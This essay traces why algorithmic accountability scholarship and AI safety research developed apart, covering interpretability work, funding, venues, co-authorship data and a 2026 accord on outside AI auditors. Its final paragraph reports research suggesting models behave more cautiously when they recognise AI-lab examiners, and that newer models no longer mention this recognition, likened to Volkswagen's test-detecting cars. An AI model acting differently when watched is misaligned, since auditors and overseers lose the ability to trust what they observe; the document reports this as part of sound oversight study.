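The meanings overlap most for opacity, because the safety researchers also meant the third of Burrell's three kinds, which comes from the way machine learning works. But a company could understand its model perfectly and still conceal it from the people it scores, and better visualisation tools would not help those people.

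Both literatures discuss checks that can be used only rarely. In a footnote, Kroll and colleagues observed that computer scientists treat later review by a court as an "oracle", a source of correct answers that a programmer can consult only rarely. The cleaning robot has a similar problem because its inspectors are reliable but impractical to consult often. Citron's calculation about expert witnesses in benefits hearings also dealt with a check too costly to repeat in every case.

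The main difference is that the robot's inspectors decide whether it did what they wanted, whereas a court can decide that what the operator wanted was unlawful. CompuCredit's model may have worked exactly as the company intended when it penalised customers for paying for therapy. If so, this was not an accident as *Concrete Problems* defines the term, but the customers still had a complaint.

Control likewise means different things to engineers and to the people a system affects. Idaho's officials could change their budget formula whenever they liked, so it was under control in the engineers' sense, but the people whose budgets it cut had to sue to get it changed. The engineers' sense also matters to courts, because an order to correct a system achieves little if the operator does not know how to correct it.

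### Interpretability as alignment research

The works cited under transparency included a 2015 Google blog post by Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka. They began with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to make a trained network respond more strongly to a chosen category. When they chose dumbbells, the images showed dumbbells with human arms attached, which suggested that the network had learned from photographs of people lifting weights. Olah, who was also a lead author of *Concrete Problems*, later worked on interpretability at OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2020 he and his colleagues described small groups of connected units, such as detectors for wheels and windows that fed into a detector for cars. But many units responded to several unrelated things, so researchers began training a second network to separate a model's activity into a larger number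 of "features", ideally with one meaning each.

Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had extracted millions of features from one of its language models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. In 2025 the company traced how a model added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit, but when someone asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was the carry-the-one method taught in school. The researchers said their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. As of 2026, researchers can find and alter some of what a large model represents, but they cannot routinely explain in full why it produced a particular answer.

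## Why the two bodies of work developed apart

*Concrete Problems* called research on fairness and transparency urgent but cited almost none of the legal scholarship on either. Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers at the time about why the two groups had so little contact, so the evidence is indirect and comes from what they wrote, where they presented it and who funded it. At least five explanations are plausible, but each fits only part of this evidence.

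### Control of institutions and control of software

Perhaps accountability scholars wanted to control the institutions that use software, while safety researchers wanted to control the software itself. The difference shows in the emissions scandal of 2015, when Volkswagen was found to have programmed cars to recognise an official test and run more cleanly during it. The cars did what the company wanted, so this was not an accident as *Concrete Problems* defines the term, and better control over the engine software would only have made the fraud more reliable.

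Kroll and colleagues mentioned cars of this kind in a statement for "Unlocking the Black Box", a conference at Yale Law School in April 2016, but their remedy counts against the explanation. They asked policymakers to think in terms of invariants, which are facts about a program that hold for any input. For example, a hospital's software might encrypt every patient record before storing it. To find out whether a thief could read the stored records, a reviewer needs to learn only when the software encrypts and decrypts them and who can use the keys. This is a guarantee about software, much like the ones Russell and colleagues recommended under verification. Russell and colleagues also wanted research on legal liability, which is a way to control institutions.

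The two groups' tools therefore overlapped. Their different aims better explain why the two bodies of work developed apart, because a lawyer for someone refused a loan may need to challenge the lender's purpose itself.

### Access to systems

Sweeney, Datta and ProPublica's reporters had to study commercial systems from outside, without seeing the formulas, so they counted outcomes. Half of the *Concrete Problems* team worked at Google Brain, where researchers could inspect a neural network's internals and still not understand how it worked. This difference in access explains much of the difference in the two groups' methods.

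Access to the systems explains the separation less well. Burrell could read every weight in her digit recogniser. Kate Crawford, who proposed procedural rights for people whom companies score, worked at Microsoft, while the safety researchers Russell, Dewey and Tegmark were all at universities. Scholars and lawyers who did obtain access did not turn to safety research. The plaintiffs in Idaho received the whole budget formula and kept asking whether the state could lawfully use it to cut people's benefits.

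### Present harms and future systems

Accountability scholarship tended to address harms that had already happened, while safety research tended to address future ones, but there were exceptions in both fields. Welfare recipients in Colorado had already lost benefits when Citron wrote about them, whereas some of the research priorities of 2015 concerned machines that might resist being switched off. But *Concrete Problems* chose problems that researchers could study in existing systems. In May 2016, six weeks before the paper appeared, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky, and the crash killed its driver. In the accountability literature, the European scholars who argued about explanations in 2016 and 2017 were discussing a law that had not yet taken effect.

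In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions: how advanced the technology is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they might be. The same research often counts as near-term on one question and long-term on another. A lending model that charges poor borrowers more, and so makes them more likely to default, is ordinary present-day software, but its effect on a neighbourhood could build up over decades. Research on such a model is hard to classify by date alone.

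### Workshops, law reviews and money

In December 2014 Solon Barocas, later one of Kroll's co-authors, and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). It became the main meeting place for computer scientists who worked on discrimination. Lawyers published mostly in law reviews, which can take a year or more to print an article, while *Concrete Problems* went straight online as a preprint. Someone who followed only law reviews or only preprints could easily miss work in the other.

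Funding also differed. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk, to 37 projects on keeping AI beneficial. The list includes some work close to the concerns of the accountability scholars:

- Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, received a grant for "Explanations for Complex AI Systems".
- Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State, planned to make AI more transparent by detecting and explaining anomalies.
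- Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School, studied how to regulate autonomous agents.
- Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at Michigan, studied threats that AI might pose to the financial system.

Research on explanation could therefore get funding from the start. Accountability to the people affected was much harder to find among the funded projects. None of the project titles mentions credit scores, sentencing or welfare, and Wellman's project on finance dealt with the stability of markets, not with borrowers. Accountability research got a large fund of its own in January 2017, when the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and other donors announced $27 million for work on the ethics and governance of AI, based at MIT and Harvard. The separation was already visible in 2016, so this fund could not have caused it.

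The two fields overlapped at several meetings. The first FAT/ML workshop took place at NIPS, a machine learning conference that many safety researchers also attended. At the 2016 workshop, Sarah Bird, Barocas, Crawford and two colleagues presented *Exploring or Exploiting?*, on the ethics of systems that learn by experimenting on people. *Concrete Problems* had covered almost the same subject a few months earlier under the name "safe exploration".

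The White House also held a series of public workshops on AI that year. Edward Felten, Kroll's co-author, helped lead them as a deputy chief technology officer. One workshop covered law and governance, another safety and control, and a third the social and economic effects of AI. The government's October report discussed fairness and safety in the same chapter, though participants could have attended the workshop on only one of those topics.

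The Future of Life Institute itself took up a question from the accountability literature in January 2017. Its conference at Asilomar, California, produced 23 principles for AI. Under one of them, any automated system involved in a judicial decision should provide "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority". Eric Loomis had not received such an explanation in Wisconsin six months earlier. The principle had no legal force, but it shows that people in the safety network knew about the problem and thought it belonged among their principles.

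The best explanation for the missing citations is probably that the two bodies of work appeared in different venues, since this doesn't assume any disagreement between them. The difference in venues explains less about the grants, because the institute chose what to fund and could have invited proposals on criminal risk scores if it had thought them central.

### Doubts about priorities

Some accountability scholars thought worry about future machines was a problem. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a *New York Times* essay of June 2016, Crawford argued that affluent white men were the loudest voices on superintelligence, and that people who already faced discrimination had more immediate reasons to fear AI. In October she and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Their article, *There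 Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*, called for studies of how such systems affect the communities around them.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the "distraction argument". It depends on whether money and attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. Some of the attention probably would have, because newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The case is weaker for money, because Musk gave his for research on advanced AI and probably would not have spent it on studying parole scores.

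Engineers have a complaint in the other direction, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument", that a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" gives them nothing definite to build. Cynthia Dwork's fairness condition and Chouldechova's identity are partial answers. Both are exact enough to program, but a designer still has to decide which people count as similar and which error matters more.

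There is little sign of the scoping complaint in the safety agendas of the time. The dispute also looks less like a feud because Russell and colleagues had thanked Calo and cited his work a year before he and Crawford published their criticism. The doubts could be a result of the separation as well as a cause, because the groups were already meeting in different places when Crawford wrote.

### Two legal articles that took up both concerns

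The lawyer Matthew Scherer covered both opaque software and loss of control in one article, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). He argued that AI is hard to regulate before its release because it is opaque and because developers can work without large, visible facilities, scatter across many countries and combine parts that others made for different purposes. He also distinguished cases where the owner of a released system cannot stop it but someone else can from cases where nobody can.

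Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability for accidents. Anyone harmed by an uncertified system could sue without proving carelessness and could collect the full amount from any company responsible. If such a system did $1 million of damage and its maker had gone bankrupt, the victim could recover the whole million from the firm that operated it. Companies would have a reason to submit to inspection but could still sell uncertified products. The plan works best for injuries that a victim can notice and trace, because someone who never learns that she was rejected for a job because of a score cannot sue, whether or not the system was certified.

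In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed a regulator modelled on the agency that approves new medicines. It could require the riskier kinds of programs to be tested before release. He sketched a scale of complexity that ran from programs whose behaviour is fully determined, through programs that are hard to predict or explain, to machines that can improve themselves. The scale would cover both a benefits formula and a superintelligence. But it ranks programs by how hard they are to predict, so Idaho's budget formula, which was simple arithmetic, would have ranked near the bottom even though it harmed thousands of people.

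These articles suggest that the subjects were not too different to combine. They are weaker evidence of contact between the groups, because a single lawyer who had read both kinds of work wrote each one, and neither came out of a collaboration between them.

### Later readings of the split

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at Cambridge research centres on the future of AI, described two camps in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019). One was concerned with near-term problems such as privacy and bias, and the other with the long-term effects of much more capable systems. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the division was a mistake because decisions about today's systems affect what people can do about later ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone agreed that there was a division but doubted that it should be defined by time.

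In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested the vocabulary of *Concrete Problems* on real failures and concluded that it concentrates on the developer's control and neglects everyone else involved. (Their newest references date from 2020, so the paper is probably older than its posting date.) The driver in the fatal Tesla crash could have overridden the car at any moment, but investigators found that he relied on the system too much and did not understand its limits. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could have reviewed how operators behaved on earlier trips but rarely did, and the investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

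Their example of scalable oversight is a system that IBM built to advise on cancer treatment at a Texas hospital, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from learning from patients' records, so it learned from treatment guidelines and journal articles instead. Then regulators approved a new drug after trials in 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines, but four cases were too few to change the system's recommendations.

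The Tesla and Uber cases resemble the Colorado case, where caseworkers could overrule the benefits software but seldom did. They support the claim that whether a safeguard works depends on people and institutions. They are less convincing as a reason to set aside the technical vocabulary, because Uber's software also failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crossing, and a better detector might have saved her. Raji and Dobbe were at the AI Now Institute, which Crawford had co-founded, so their paper also presents one side's view.

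Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh questioned whether safety research was ever as remote from present harms as its critics supposed. Their literature review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), found a great deal of work on practical problems, such as systems that fail when someone slightly alters their input. They argued that defining the field by existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or ruins its future, drives away researchers who do not share that concern. On this reading, the split comes partly from what people choose to call safety. All four papers recommend bringing the groups closer or broadening the definition of safety, and none was written as a history of 2014 to 2017.

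### Co-authorship since 2020

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation in more recent work. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with a single paper, and reported that 83.1% of the links joined two people in the same camp.

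The apparent preference for co-authors in the same camp depends on how the study treated the 2,328 authors, 51% of the total, who had a mixed record. The preference looks strong because 83.1% of links fall within a camp, while random pairing would give about 51% if the links joined only the 1,233 authors labelled pure safety and the 1,003 labelled pure ethics. However, the figures for each camp, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, combine to exactly 83.1% only if every link counted belongs to one camp or runs between the two. Someone who has written only safety papers cannot have written one with someone who has written only ethics papers, so the 16.9% of links that cross the divide must include people with mixed records whom the study assigned to a side. A different rule for assigning them could change the percentage.

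Another of their measurements shows a smaller divide. Co-authors are one step apart, two people who share a co-author are two steps apart, and so on. Within five steps, 23.6% of pairs of safety authors were connected, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp and 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected within five steps to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The ethics authors were scattered among themselves rather than a close group isolated from the safety authors.

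The study cannot show what happened between 2014 and 2017 because it begins three years later. By then the FAT/ML workshops had grown into a conference, and large language models soon brought many new people into both fields. The study would also have missed most of the earlier literature because it excludes law reviews, where *The Scored Society* and *Accountable Algorithms* appeared, and preprints such as *Concrete Problems*.

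Labeling papers by their vocabulary also causes problems. "Interpretability" and "formal verification" count as safety terms, while "transparency" and "algorithmic accountability" count as ethics terms. *Accountable Algorithms*, which uses verification to achieve accountability, would probably count as mixed, and two papers on the same opaque model could end up in opposite camps. Even a perfect count of co-authors could not identify the cause of the separation, because disagreement, lack of contact and different funders would all produce the same missing links. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, which is plausible but not tested by their data.

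### Outside auditors for AI companies

The two groups now meet most clearly over audits. Accountability researchers developed outside tests for companies that would not open their systems, and safety researchers want independent checks on companies that cannot fully predict theirs. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that calls for such checks. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of supervision:

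1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. They should also prevent it from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
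4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

On December 3, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The risks named in the accord come from the safety agenda, so an auditor could confirm that all the controls work without checking whether a model treats Black and white job applicants alike.

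Little is known about how independent the auditors are. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them, or accept a contract so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments, so stricter qualifications might bring her business, but the gap she describes is real. Another commercial auditor, writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), asked for rules, partly to protect careful firms from cheaper and less careful ones. New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to publish a summary of each audit, but none of the companies' December deadlines is for publication.

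The deadlines do not specify the auditors' access either. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. When assessors did see confidential material, the developer could heavily influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors published. Earlier research on auditing AI models explained why outside tests miss things that access to a model's weights would reveal.

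Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a lead author of *Concrete Problems*, made a more specific offer two weeks before the accord. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported that Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove confidential or security-sensitive details, but not findings it merely disliked.

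Lilian Edwards, who had doubted in 2017 that a right to an explanation would help people much, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She expected decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that auditors with desks and badges make friends with the staff they are supposed to criticise. He also thought that a million documents would be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to employees. An auditor who stays away from the company avoids those friendships but may not learn which employees to talk to.

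Jacob Steinhardt, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, now leads Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that tests models. In August 2026 its researchers gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer people from AI laboratories more cautiously. An auditor whom the model recognises might therefore see better behaviour than a customer would. Krywko reported that some older models mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect an emissions test, which investigators could look for, but a model can learn to respond differently to its examiners without anyone writing such code.
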